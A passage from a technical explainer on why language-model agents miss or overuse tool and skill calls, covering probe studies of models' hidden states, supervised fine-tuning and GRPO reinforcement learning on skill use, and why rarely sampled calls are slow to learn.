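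High call rates matter most in work that needs several skills. If a job needs four skills and the model calls each with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it calls all four in about 13% of sessions (0.6⁴). At Anthropic's 90% target, it would call all four in about 66%. These figures only illustrate how quickly misses add up, because real decisions aren't independent and a model can load a skill late, after an attempt goes wrong.

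The experiment covers many conditions, but most have only 10 trials per task, model and harness, so the estimates are imprecise. Two groups of 10 differ significantly only if their rates are at least 40 points apart. When the starting rate is 50%, a single comparison has an 18% chance of detecting a 25-point change, so a null result for pressure or task wording would be weak evidence that it has no effect. Comparisons with the 60-trial baseline, however, have a 53% chance of detecting a 25-point drop.

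The design also doesn't control the order of the list, although earlier research found that models retrieve entries less accurately from the middle of a long list than from either end. It doesn't isolate what makes harnesses differ, either. In a cost pilot, the first request to Sonnet 5.5 carried 19,434 tokens in Claude Code and 2,300 in Pi, mostly system instructions and tool definitions. Four skill listings of 100 tokens each, added to these requests, would make up about 2% of the prompt in Claude Code and 15% in Pi. It is not known whether this difference affects the invocation rate.

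### Does the model fail to recognise the need, or fail to act on it?

Even when a useful tool's description is clear and nothing in the prompt discourages a call, a model might skip the tool because its internal computation doesn't distinguish tasks it can do alone from tasks it can't. That model needs better training or better information. Or the computation might make this distinction, and the model might still answer without the tool. Then it might be enough to detect that internal distinction and use it to trigger a call.

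Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to find out which is true of ordinary tools. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and tasks. Six involve calculation, six facts, and six following a procedure step by step, such as working out what a piece of code will print. In 15 environments one tool call can complete a task, and in the other three a task needs three calls, each using the result of the one before.

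The tasks have three levels of difficulty. Most models can do the easy ones without help, such as adding 20 and 20 or naming the capital of France. They sometimes succeed at the medium ones. The hard ones are nearly impossible unaided, and include arithmetic with trillion-scale numbers and questions about fictional entities, which no training data could cover. There are 1,080 tasks for training and 2,700 for testing.

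Sun and colleagues tested six open models, four from the Qwen3 family with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. By default, these models made too many calls. On the 750 easy single-call tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls, about two per task.

The researchers then tried to reduce the calls with instructions. They also tried a version in which the model first had to reason about whether it needed a tool. The table shows the average change from the default prompt, with accuracy in percentage points:

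| Method | Calls per easy task | Calls per hard task | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools "only if necessary" | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| Tools are expensive, use them sparingly | −0.55 | −0.35 | −6.3 | −11.1 | −8.4 |
| Use tools sparingly, and reason first | −1.12 | −0.84 | −9.9 | −29.3 | −19.7 |
| Do not use any tools | −0.72 | −0.69 | −18.1 | −41.4 | −28.7 |
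| Sun and colleagues' own method | −0.66 | −0.24 | −1.1 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

Asking for calls "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks, and accuracy fell. Sun and colleagues call the reduction indiscriminate, which is a little too strong for this instruction, since it removed more calls from easy tasks than from hard ones. The outright ban was indiscriminate, removing about 0.7 calls per task at both difficulty levels. Every model had started with more than 0.9 calls per task, so some calls continued despite the ban.

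Requiring the model to reason first gave mixed results. For Qwen3-14B, it halved the accuracy lost per avoided call on easy tasks, but the loss on hard tasks remained high. The Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but then failed to produce a valid call, so almost no tools ran. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger one. These failures also lower the averages in the table's reasoning row.

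The Llama results are the clearest case here of a model identifying a need but not acting on it. The output stated the right decision only in ordinary prose. But the failure appeared only when the researchers changed the prompt to require reasoning, so it may reflect these models' trouble with producing a two-part output more than a general gap between judgment and action.

To look for a signal that doesn't depend on what the model writes, Sun and colleagues used a probe. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate program that tries to predict something from those numbers. It takes four steps:

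1. Run each task with no tools available. If the model fails, label the task as needing a tool. If it succeeds, label it as not needing one. The labels are specific to each model.
2. Give the model the task in the normal way and record the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before it has written anything.
3. Join the hidden states from all layers into one long list *h*, and use 900 training tasks to fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* in the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))).
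4. Apply the formula to 2,250 new tasks, with *p* as the estimated probability that the task needs a tool.

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen task that needs a tool a higher score than a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes' scores ranged from 0.89 for the smallest model to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B, with scores above 0.92 for both Llama models.

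Sun and colleagues then used the probe to control the models. If *p* is below a chosen threshold, their program starts the model's answer with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." If *p* is above it, the program starts the answer with a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite. With the threshold at 0.5, this removed 38% of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Among the instructions with a similar accuracy, the best removed only 4.2% of calls. The Llama models often didn't follow the opening sentence, so to control them the program had to write the beginning of the call or of the final answer itself.

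Outside the benchmark, the method also cut searches by up to 56% with no loss of accuracy in Search-o1, a system in which a model searches for information while it reasons. Fine-tuning the models on 900 examples, and later on 6,000, worked less well and did not consistently reduce calls.

There is strong evidence that the models contain a usable signal of when they need a tool, but a probe can't establish that they "know" this, as Sun and colleagues conclude. The probe might only be detecting tasks that look hard, since trillion-scale arithmetic looks very different from 20 + 20. However, the probes still scored 0.83 to 0.96 within a single level of difficulty, and they transferred to environments they weren't trained on, provided these were in the same category. Some environments at one level may still be harder than others, so a probe could score well partly by recognising the type of task.

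A larger problem is that information can be present in a model without affecting its output. Sun and colleagues chose the weights *w* to make the best prediction, but the model may not combine the same numbers that way when it scores the first token of a call. A more direct test would change the hidden state along the direction the probe found and check whether the calls change. Adding the opening sentence to the prompt is less direct, because the new text could steer the model even if the model had never used the signal itself.

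The result also can't simply be reversed to explain missed skills. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and they usually erred by making needless calls. Each environment supplied tools made for its tasks, and a call often returned the answer outright, whereas loading a skill returns only instructions. A coding agent also has many other ways to begin a job.

### When a tool is needed but doesn't help

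The labels in When2Tool record whether a model fails on its own. They don't record whether the tool would have changed the result. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured both. They ran seven models on six sets of tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. Each model did every task without the tool, with compulsory use of the tool, and with a free choice. If *s* is the score on a task, from 0 to 1, the benefit of the tool is

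benefit = *s*(with tool) − *s*(without tool)

A model that already gets the maximum score of 1 without a tool can't benefit from it, so a model's need for help limits how much a tool can improve its score. But even a model that needs a lot of help may get none from the tool it has.

In one test, the models had to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, and another language model checked the facts. The last two columns give the share of tasks with a search in brackets:

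| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Free choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral 3.1 is the best parallel to a model skipping a skill. It never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13. Llama 3.2 searched every time, which helped on average, but many of the searches were unnecessary. GPT-5.5 didn't search in two-thirds of tasks, and its performance barely suffered.

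The last column overstates what a better decision could achieve. It uses the higher of two scores for each task, chosen after both are known, and some of the difference between them is chance. Chance especially affects the scores for GPT-5.5, which Wu and colleagues had to run at a setting that makes its answers vary, whereas they ran the open models at a temperature of zero.

GPT-OSS-120B often needed help with a subject but didn't benefit from searching. Without search, it gave a poor or middling description of 350 of the 500 subjects, and searching improved 154 of those, or 44%. A model that knew exactly which subjects it described poorly, and searched only for those, would therefore still make many searches that didn't help. Searching also made 48 of the 150 good descriptions worse.

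Wu and colleagues also asked each model whether it needed help with a task, without mentioning any tool, so its stated need can be compared with its true need and its later call. The models went wrong at different steps, so neither failing to recognise need nor failing to act on it explains them all. GPT-OSS-120B judged its need fairly well and mostly searched when it had said it needed help, but those searches often didn't help. Llama 3.2's calls had little to do with the need it stated. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need, and sometimes searched after saying it needed no help.

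Like Sun and colleagues, this group trained small programs to predict from a model's hidden states whether it needed a tool, but they used only the final layer. These predictions were more accurate than most of the models' own statements about whether they needed one. When the program decided for Mistral 3.1 whether to search, the model searched in 73% of tasks and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. Mistral's hidden states therefore contained information that could have prevented many of its missed calls.

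On a set of word problems with very large numbers, the same remedy raised Mistral's calculator use from 5% to 43% of problems but lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.43. To gain from a calculator, a model has to write a valid expression and use the result correctly. Llama 3.2 was worse at this. It called the calculator on 97% of the problems and solved 2% of them, but it solved 14% when Wu and colleagues allowed calls on only a fifth of the problems.

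They also tried to predict benefit directly from the hidden states, with much less success. Need depends on the model and the task, whereas benefit also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. Adding a description of the tool to the prompt did not consistently improve the predictions. They capped answers at 512 tokens and checked only 100 of the automated factual judgments by hand, but these limits affect the exact scores more than the contrast between need and benefit.

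The benefit of a skill is probably even harder to predict. What a calculator returns is roughly known, but a skill's value depends on its body, which the model hasn't read. Even if a model correctly predicts that it will struggle with an audit, it may have no good way to tell from 83 short descriptions which skill would help, or whether any would.

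## How does training teach a model to write a call?

Developers mostly teach models to write calls through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the Hacker News comment conflated. Fine-tuning needs example traces, whereas reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score the model's attempts. Other models now write many of the examples that people once wrote.

### What pretraining leaves out

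Training begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. A model trained on such text can usually explain what a function does and write plausible arguments for it.

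Pretraining text contains few records of someone using a set of tools to do a job, calling one, reading the result and choosing the next. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) describes long tool-use traces like these as rare in real-world data, and their scarcity as the main bottleneck in training agents. The exact format of a call may also be missing. For example, DeepSeek introduced a new format with its own special token for its V4 models, so older web pages can't contain examples of it.

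Developers can make such examples themselves instead of waiting for them to appear on the web. Some add them during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text. DeepSeek added agentic data, meaning data about models acting through tools, at this stage, and *MidTool* (2026) describes a method for generating tool-use data for it. Some models are therefore trained on tool calls before fine-tuning begins.

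### Imitating traces

In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a trace and training adjusts its weights to make the model-written parts more probable. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKT*, a study of training models to use skills, write the loss (the quantity that training reduces) as

loss = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over the positions *t* that the model wrote

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gives it based on all earlier tokens. The sum includes tokens in the model's reasoning, calls and replies, but not those in the system instructions, user messages or tool results.

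In the Tokyo weather example, the harness supplies the result, "15 degrees, sunny". Developers mask tool results like this one, which means leaving them out of the loss. If the loss included those tokens, training would teach the model to invent weather reports instead of stopping after the call and waiting for a real one. The result still stays in the prompt, because the model has to learn to write an answer that depends on it.

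The same loss teaches a habit of when to call. In the simplified choice between starting a call and starting an answer in prose, *d* is the difference between their scores and *P* is the probability of the call. A trace that begins with a call pushes *d* up in proportion to 1 − *P*, and a trace that begins with prose pushes it down in proportion to *P*. If a fraction *f* of the traces begin with a call, the pushes cancel when

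*f*(1 − *P*) = (1 − *f*)*P*, which gives *P* = *f*

If 30 of 100 traces begin with a call, and nothing in their prompts distinguishes those 30 from the rest, training moves the model towards calling 30% of the time. If those 30 prompts are all questions about today's weather, the model can learn to call for such questions and answer the others directly. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model when to call without anyone writing down a rule.

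A model trained to imitate traces also copies their mistakes. If whoever wrote the traces often ignored a useful tool, a model that imitates them perfectly will ignore it just as often. Choosing who writes the traces and which ones to keep therefore affects the invocation rate before reinforcement learning starts.

### Who writes the traces?

At first, models learned to write calls from human examples. For WebGPT, presented in 2021, OpenAI recorded people answering questions with a text-only web browser, then trained a model to imitate their searches, clicks and quotations. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places WebGPT among the early systems that moved from only adding retrieved text to a prompt towards letting a model interact with its sources.

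Toolformer, a 2023 system from Meta, needed far less human work, because the model labelled its own training data. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and software ran them. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier for the model to predict. A calculator's result, for instance, might help predict a percentage later in the sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls. Filtering the calls this way tested whether each one helped and had the right format, although a call that improves prediction of the next few words may not help the model complete a task.

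Collecting many human traces is expensive, and *SENTINEL* (2026) describes synthetic data as a common strategy for training tool-using agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines a typical process in which one model invents a task, another works through it with simulated tool results, and only traces that pass a check enter the training set.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that generated 161,608 training samples with about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 8,000 tokens per sample. The samples covered choosing tools, writing arguments from earlier results and checking the outcome. A model trained on this data alone scored 60 points on Tau²-Bench, a test of tool use in customer-service conversations, without reinforcement learning dedicated to tools. A model can therefore learn a good deal of tool use by imitating simulated examples.

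When a model invents both the task and the tool's replies for a synthetic trace, the task may be one that no real sequence of calls could complete. According to *SENTINEL*, a system named Firefly addresses this by exploring real tools first and then writing tasks to fit the results. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* starts from ordinary documents that describe how someone solved a problem in several steps, and turns those steps into calls. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on the resulting traces improved its performance on a benchmark of multi-turn function calling by 14.9%.

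If developers build every task around a tool, the traces also contain few examples of correctly not using one. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by altering tasks whose correct call is already known. Some versions add distractor tools, and others replace the user's request with an irrelevant one or remove a detail that the call needs. The right reply may then be to ask a question or decline, and a language model judges the reply. These cases are for reinforcement learning, but example traces need similar variety to teach a model when not to call a tool.

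### Fine-tuning on skills

Tan and colleagues built a large set of traces focused on skills. They chose 2,000 public skills and had DeepSeek V4 Pro write 4,000 tasks, each requiring one, two or three of them. They also had the model attempt each task with and without its skills, to confirm that the task depended on them. Four models then solved the tasks in two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and DeepAgents.

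DeepSeek V4 Pro was also one of those four, even though it loaded a skill in only 1 of 120 smart-contract audits. To get traces that used skills well, Tan and colleagues kept a trace only if it got full marks and opened every supplied skill, and if a language model judged that each skill had guided the work and that the agent had applied it correctly. Of 32,000 possible combinations of task, model and harness, 27,164 yielded an acceptable trace.

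They then fine-tuned two small models. The larger, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 5.8 to 15.8 points out of 100 on the SkillsBench tasks in OpenCode, and from 55.2 to 72.5 on SkillEval, a set of new tasks from the same generator. The SkillsBench gain is stronger evidence of a general improvement, because SkillEval's tasks resemble the training tasks in form. Even so, 15.8 is a low score, and the model was still not a capable agent after training on good traces.

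Several comparisons help explain the gains:

- Across both benchmarks and both harnesses, the fine-tuned model gained between 8.7 and 18.9 points when it had skills, but between 0.5 and 5.7 when it didn't. It had therefore learned mostly to use the skills in front of it, rather than absorbing general knowledge from the traces.
- Fine-tuning on a comparable set of traces without the checks and repairs lowered the average on all four benchmarks in the study.
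- Traces from DeepAgents raised the SkillsBench score in OpenCode to 11.6, compared with 15.8 for traces from OpenCode itself. Across the four such comparisons, switching harness kept between 49% and 58% of the gain.

The last comparison is relevant to the idea that skills are too new. A model trained on many skills in one harness may still use them less well in another, because the traces also teach it how that harness lists and opens skills. Training on traces from both harnesses nearly closed the gap, with average scores within 2.8 points of the specialised models.

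These experiments don't show how much of the gain came from opening skills more often, because the benchmarks score only the finished work. The model may have called more skills, followed them more closely, or both. Every skill supplied in the training tasks was necessary, so a model could imitate those traces well by opening everything on the list, which would be a bad habit when the list has 83 overlapping skills.

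### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning starts with a task and no example solution. The current model makes several attempts, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores each one. An outcome reward depends only on whether the attempt solved the task, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then has to determine which of the thousands of tokens in a rollout to make more likely.

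The usual answer is a policy gradient, in which "policy" means the model's probabilities for what to write next. The goal is to increase the average reward over all the rollouts the model might write, which is the sum of each rollout's probability times its reward *R*. The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to raise this average fastest. Since the gradient of a probability *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*, the result is

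gradient of average reward = average of (*R* × gradient of log *p*(rollout))

The right-hand side is easy to estimate by sampling rollouts and averaging. Log *p*(rollout) is a sum over tokens, as in fine-tuning. Tool results again drop out of the calculation because their probability doesn't depend on the model's weights.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this rule would raise the probability of every successful rollout, even on tasks that the model always solves. Many recent systems therefore compare each rollout with others on the same task. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives rollout *i* an advantage of

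*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and uses *A*ᵢ in place of *R* in the policy gradient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes eight attempts at a task and solves three:

| Rollouts | Loaded the skill? | Solved? | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | No | Yes | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 | No | No | 0 | −0.77 |

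The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a success has an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or 1.29. Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. In the two rollouts that loaded the skill, rewarding success therefore also makes the model more likely to write the token that opened the call and the tokens that named the skill, even if the reward program doesn't refer to the skill.

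The total push toward calling equals the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that called. A rollout with the call contributes *A*ᵢ(1 − *P*) to the change in *d*, and a rollout without it contributes −*A*ᵢ*P*. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the terms with *P* cancel. Here the two rollouts that called give a sum of 2 × 1.29 = 2.58, so the call becomes more likely. If one of the two had failed, the group would have only two successes, with an advantage of 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure, and the sum would be 1.15. If both had failed and at least one other rollout had succeeded, the sum would be negative.

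This comparison is fairer than comparing benchmark trials with and without a call, because all eight rollouts attempt the same task. Calling skills mainly on easy tasks therefore doesn't make the calls look more useful than they are. But training can still credit the wrong tokens. The two successful rollouts might also have begun with a better plan, and the call would share the credit. A needless call in a successful rollout gets the same positive advantage as the useful steps around it. For tokens that are equally common in successes and failures, the advantages tend to cancel out over many groups, though not in any one group.

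If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The model also can't learn that calling the skill would have helped from a group in which no rollout calls it, so it learns rare calls slowly.

GRPO also limits each update in two ways. It clips the ratio between the new probability of the rollout's text and its probability before the update, so that one batch of rollouts can't change the model too much. It also subtracts a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, which is often the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. A habit of calling, or of not calling, that the model learned by imitation therefore affects both which rollouts it samples first and which probabilities the penalty keeps it close to.

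### How developers combine the stages

After pretraining its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as coding, mathematics and agent work, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then combined more than ten of these specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own attempts and learns from how the specialists' probabilities differ from its own.

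Distillation of this kind trains on the model's own attempts, as reinforcement learning does, but gives feedback at every token, as imitation does. Suppose the model reaches a point where it would start a call 12% of the time and the agent specialist would do so 60% of the time. DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so training raises the 12% even in an attempt where the model started in prose. If a specialist tends to make calls, the final model can learn to do the same without a separate reward for calling.

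DeepSeek also separated one decision to search from the model's ordinary output. In its chatbot, the software can add a special token after the user's message to have the model judge whether the message needs a web search. The software requests this judgment every time, so a search doesn't depend on the model starting one unprompted. DeepSeek says companies usually use a separate small model for such jobs, and that its method is faster because it reuses the main model's existing work on the prompt.

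*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning tasks with 1,107 different tools in total and an average of 61.9 available in each task. A checker scored the work against a written rubric, a set of rules or the expected final state of the environment. A check on the final state gives the same score whichever tools the model used, so the model learns to prefer a particular tool only if that tool makes success more likely.

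Some developers replace real tools with a language model that makes up their replies. *ToolVerse* (2026) warns that such simulations can contradict themselves, invent facts and lose track of changes the agent has made. If a simulated database loses a booking, the agent may get a low score for a good call. *ToolVerse* avoids this by turning tool definitions into programs that run. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) keeps the simulation but adds a detailed rubric for each task, including required and forbidden actions. In one example, the agent must not use a transcription tool on audio longer than 90 seconds. The reward checks this trigger condition directly, and a numerical limit is much easier to check than "when relevant".

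Training methods also change between model generations. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the developers trained GLM-4.5's agent abilities by repeatedly having the model learn from its own outputs, with supervision from task outcomes. For GLM-5, they built a reinforcement-learning system that learns continuously from long and varied sessions. A new model may therefore call tools differently because its training method changed, even if the supply of examples stayed the same.

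OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their closed models to call tools. Anthropic's guides explain how to word a skill's description, but not how many training traces contained skills, who or what wrote them, or whether calls affected the rewards. Outsiders therefore can't check directly whether these models were trained on too few examples of skills.

The missing information also makes differences between harnesses hard to explain. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro called skills more often in their own companies' harnesses than in OpenHands. Tan and colleagues' results make it plausible that training mainly in those harnesses caused the difference. But Claude Opus 4.7 called skills more often in OpenHands than in Claude Code, so familiarity with a harness can't be the whole explanation.

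### Reinforcement learning with a skill library

Some academic groups have published full accounts of reinforcement learning with skills on much smaller models. *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on two text-based environments. ALFWorld is a game of household chores, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.

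SkillRL's skills are short pieces of advice, each with a name, a principle and a note on when it applies. The process had three main steps:

1. The untrained model played the games, and OpenAI's o3 turned its successes and failures into 55 skills.
2. o3 wrote example traces that used the skills, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on them.
3. The small model trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task and a reward of 1 or 0. Along the way, o3 studied its failures and added skills, and the library grew to 100.

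Xia and colleagues included the second step because the base model "has not learned how to effectively utilize skills". Without that step, success in ALFWorld fell from 89.9% to 65.2%, below the 77.6% that GRPO reached with no skills. Giving skills to a model that hadn't learned to use them appears to have been worse than giving it none.

The table compares results on both tasks, all with the same base model. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps.

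| Training | How skills reach the model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No skills | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| GRPO | No skills | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | No skills | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| SkillRL without fine-tuning first | Software inserts them | 65.2% | 46.5% |
| SkillRL | Software inserts them | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| Skill1 | Model writes a search and ranks the results | 97.5% | 82.9% |

Skills alone may not explain SkillRL's 12.3-point lead over GRPO in ALFWorld, although Xia and colleagues attribute it to them. SkillRL also had o3's example traces, which show how to play the game as well as how to use a skill. The researchers took the GRPO score from an earlier study and did not test GRPO after fine-tuning on similar traces without skills. GiGPO, which used no skills, did slightly better than SkillRL on both tasks, so a better training algorithm can help as much as a skill library.

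SkillRL also doesn't train the decision to call. Before each attempt, the software puts all the general skills into the prompt and adds up to six other skills whose text is similar enough to the task description. Because the skills are already loaded, the model never writes a call that the reward could reinforce. It learns to follow advice in its prompt, which is closer to following AGENTS.md than to opening a `SKILL.md` file.

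Other systems also let software, rather than the model, choose which skills to supply. *SKILLGRAPH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) records which skills depend on which others, and its software puts a suitably ordered list at the start of the prompt. In *ReSkill* (2026), each skill can carry a text pattern, and the software inserts the skill at any step where that pattern matches. Both designs avoid missed calls, but their results can't show how well training would teach a model to make the choice itself.

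*Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to select skills. At the start of each rollout, the model writes a search query in ordinary language, and a fixed program returns the skills whose descriptions best match the query. The model ranks these skills, then attempts the task with the top-ranked one in its prompt. Afterwards, it writes a new skill based on the attempt, which enters the library only if the attempt succeeded.

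All the training signals come from the task outcome. The query is part of the rollout, so its tokens receive the same advantage as the actions that follow, just as a call's tokens do in GRPO. The ranking has a separate reward. For each skill *s*, the software keeps a running score *U*(*s*), and after a rollout with outcome *r* it updates every skill that the search returned:

new *U*(*s*) = (1 − *α*) × old *U*(*s*) + *α* × *r*

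The constant *α* sets how quickly old results lose influence. The model gets a higher ranking reward when its order matches the order of these scores.

Learning to select skills improved average success in ALFWorld. The full method reached 97.5%, compared with 94.0% when only the reward for ranking was removed, 91.8% without the selection stage, and 80.9% without a library. During training, the model's queries also retrieved skills that matched the tasks more closely, with average similarity rising from 0.51 to 0.60. Each training step took about 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as with plain GRPO.

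The running score measures how often attempts succeed when the search returns a skill, rather than how much the skill helps. A useless skill could score 0.95 if it is returned for an easy chore that the model already does correctly 95% of the time, while a skill that raises success on a hard chore from 10% to 50% would score only 0.5. This matters less when all the candidates fit the same chore, as they often will in a game with six types of task. In a library for general office or coding work, the candidates would vary more, and some skills could score higher just because they are returned for easier jobs.

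Skill1 comes closer than SkillRL to addressing missed calls, but every rollout still searches the library, so the model learns which skill to pick and never has to decide whether to search before starting work. An outcome reward can teach that decision only if loading a skill is an optional call within the rollout and the model makes the call in some attempts at a task and skips it in others.

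## Why is a rarely sampled call slow to learn?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce calls that appear in the model's own rollouts. If a model seldom opens a skill, most groups of rollouts contain no example of its use, and the few that do are noisy evidence of whether the skill helped. Training can also make rare calls less frequent, because a model that uses a tool badly at first scores better by avoiding it.

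### How often a group contains the call

Suppose a model opens a relevant skill with probability *p* in each rollout. All *G* rollouts in a group leave it unopened with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*, so the chance that at least one opens it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Chance of a call per rollout | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
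| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |

Judging by the invocation rates measured so far, slow learning from rare calls is plausible in some settings but unlikely in others. The lowest rate in SkillsBench was 46%. If that rate were the same on every task, 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain a call. In the smart-contract audits, DeepSeek-V4-Pro loaded a skill in 1 of 120 attempts, and at that rate only about one in eight groups of 16 would contain a call.

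A low *p* also weakens the average push towards calling. Let *s*₁ be the chance of success with the call and *s*₀ the chance without it. The average reward is *ps*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀. In the simplified choice between a call and prose, *p* depends on the score difference *d*, and the slope of that curve is *p*(1 − *p*). Raising *d* slightly therefore changes the average reward at the rate

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

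The first part is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.0099 when *p* is 0.01, so the same benefit produces a push about 25 times smaller for the rare call. If each training step changes *d* in proportion to this push, moving from 1% to 10% takes about seven times as long as moving from 10% to 50%, and moving from 0.1% to 1% takes more than nine times as long as moving from 1% to 10%.

These exact ratios don't apply to GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. But a group in which no sample makes the call still adds nothing to the call's score.

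### What a single call teaches

Take a group of 16 rollouts in which one opens the skill, and suppose that 5 of the other 15 solve the task. The push on the call's score is then that one rollout's advantage:

| Result of the rollout with the call | Solved in the group | Push on the call's score |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 of 16 | +1.29 |
| Failure | 5 of 16 | −0.67 |

Suppose the skill raises the true chance of success from 33% to 50%. Half of these groups would still push the model away from using it. The average push is +0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.98, so it takes about 40 such groups for the average to be two standard errors above zero. If only 15% of groups contain a call, training needs about 270 groups, or some 4,400 rollouts, all on tasks where the skill is relevant.

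Training gives a much clearer signal when the model can't solve the task without the skill. If one of 16 rollouts makes the call and succeeds, it is the only success and has an advantage of +3.87. If the call fails, all 16 rewards are zero, so the call isn't penalized. Developers can therefore teach a call with far fewer rollouts by choosing tasks that require it, as Tan and colleagues did for their fine-tuning traces.

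On other tasks, a sensible call can lose probability because the model makes a mistake later. If the model opens the right skill and then gets the arithmetic wrong, the call gets the same negative advantage as the arithmetic. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) warns that such indiscriminate feedback can suppress valid steps merely because they occurred in failed attempts.

### Few relevant tasks and small gains

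Any given skill is irrelevant to most training tasks. In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for 160 steps. Each step used 16 tasks, with a group of eight rollouts per task, for a total of 2,560 groups. If one task in 100 called for a given skill, and the model opened it in 1% of the rollouts for those tasks, the skill would be relevant to about 26 groups and opened in only about two.

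AI companies can train for much longer, and a model doesn't have to learn about each skill separately. Calls to different skills depend on many of the same weights, so a reward for opening one skill can strengthen a general habit of opening skills whose descriptions match the task. If that habit transfers well, a new skill benefits from rewards for older ones. Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that transfer is partial, since models kept only about half of their gains in a different harness.

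The other factor in the formula, the gain from calling, is often small. Zhu and colleagues estimated it for individual skills and found that the estimates clustered near zero as evidence accumulated. One skill that they kept to the end of training raised success by an estimated 7 percentage points, based on 310 comparisons. A call that raises success by 7 points and is sampled 1% of the time gets an average push of about 0.0007, compared with 0.125 for a call that raises success by 50 points and is sampled half the time.

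The gain from calling a skill can also vanish during training as the model gets better at working without it. In one case that Zhu and colleagues traced, the estimated success rate without a skill rose from 50% to 97% by step 39, which left little for a call to improve, and the skill's measured benefit stayed at zero. This is harmless if the skill only explains how to do the task, but not if it describes a team's preferences. If the reward program checks only that a report is accurate, a skill specifying the team's format adds nothing to the reward, so training doesn't favour opening it.

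### The learning trap

Early in training, the gain from a call may be negative because the model uses the tool badly. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, call the result a "learning trap". They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes text and images, tools for zooming in on images and selecting video frames. They fine-tuned it on 7,500 example traces, 5,500 of which used the tools, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The share of rollouts that used a tool fell from about 55% to zero in 240 steps.

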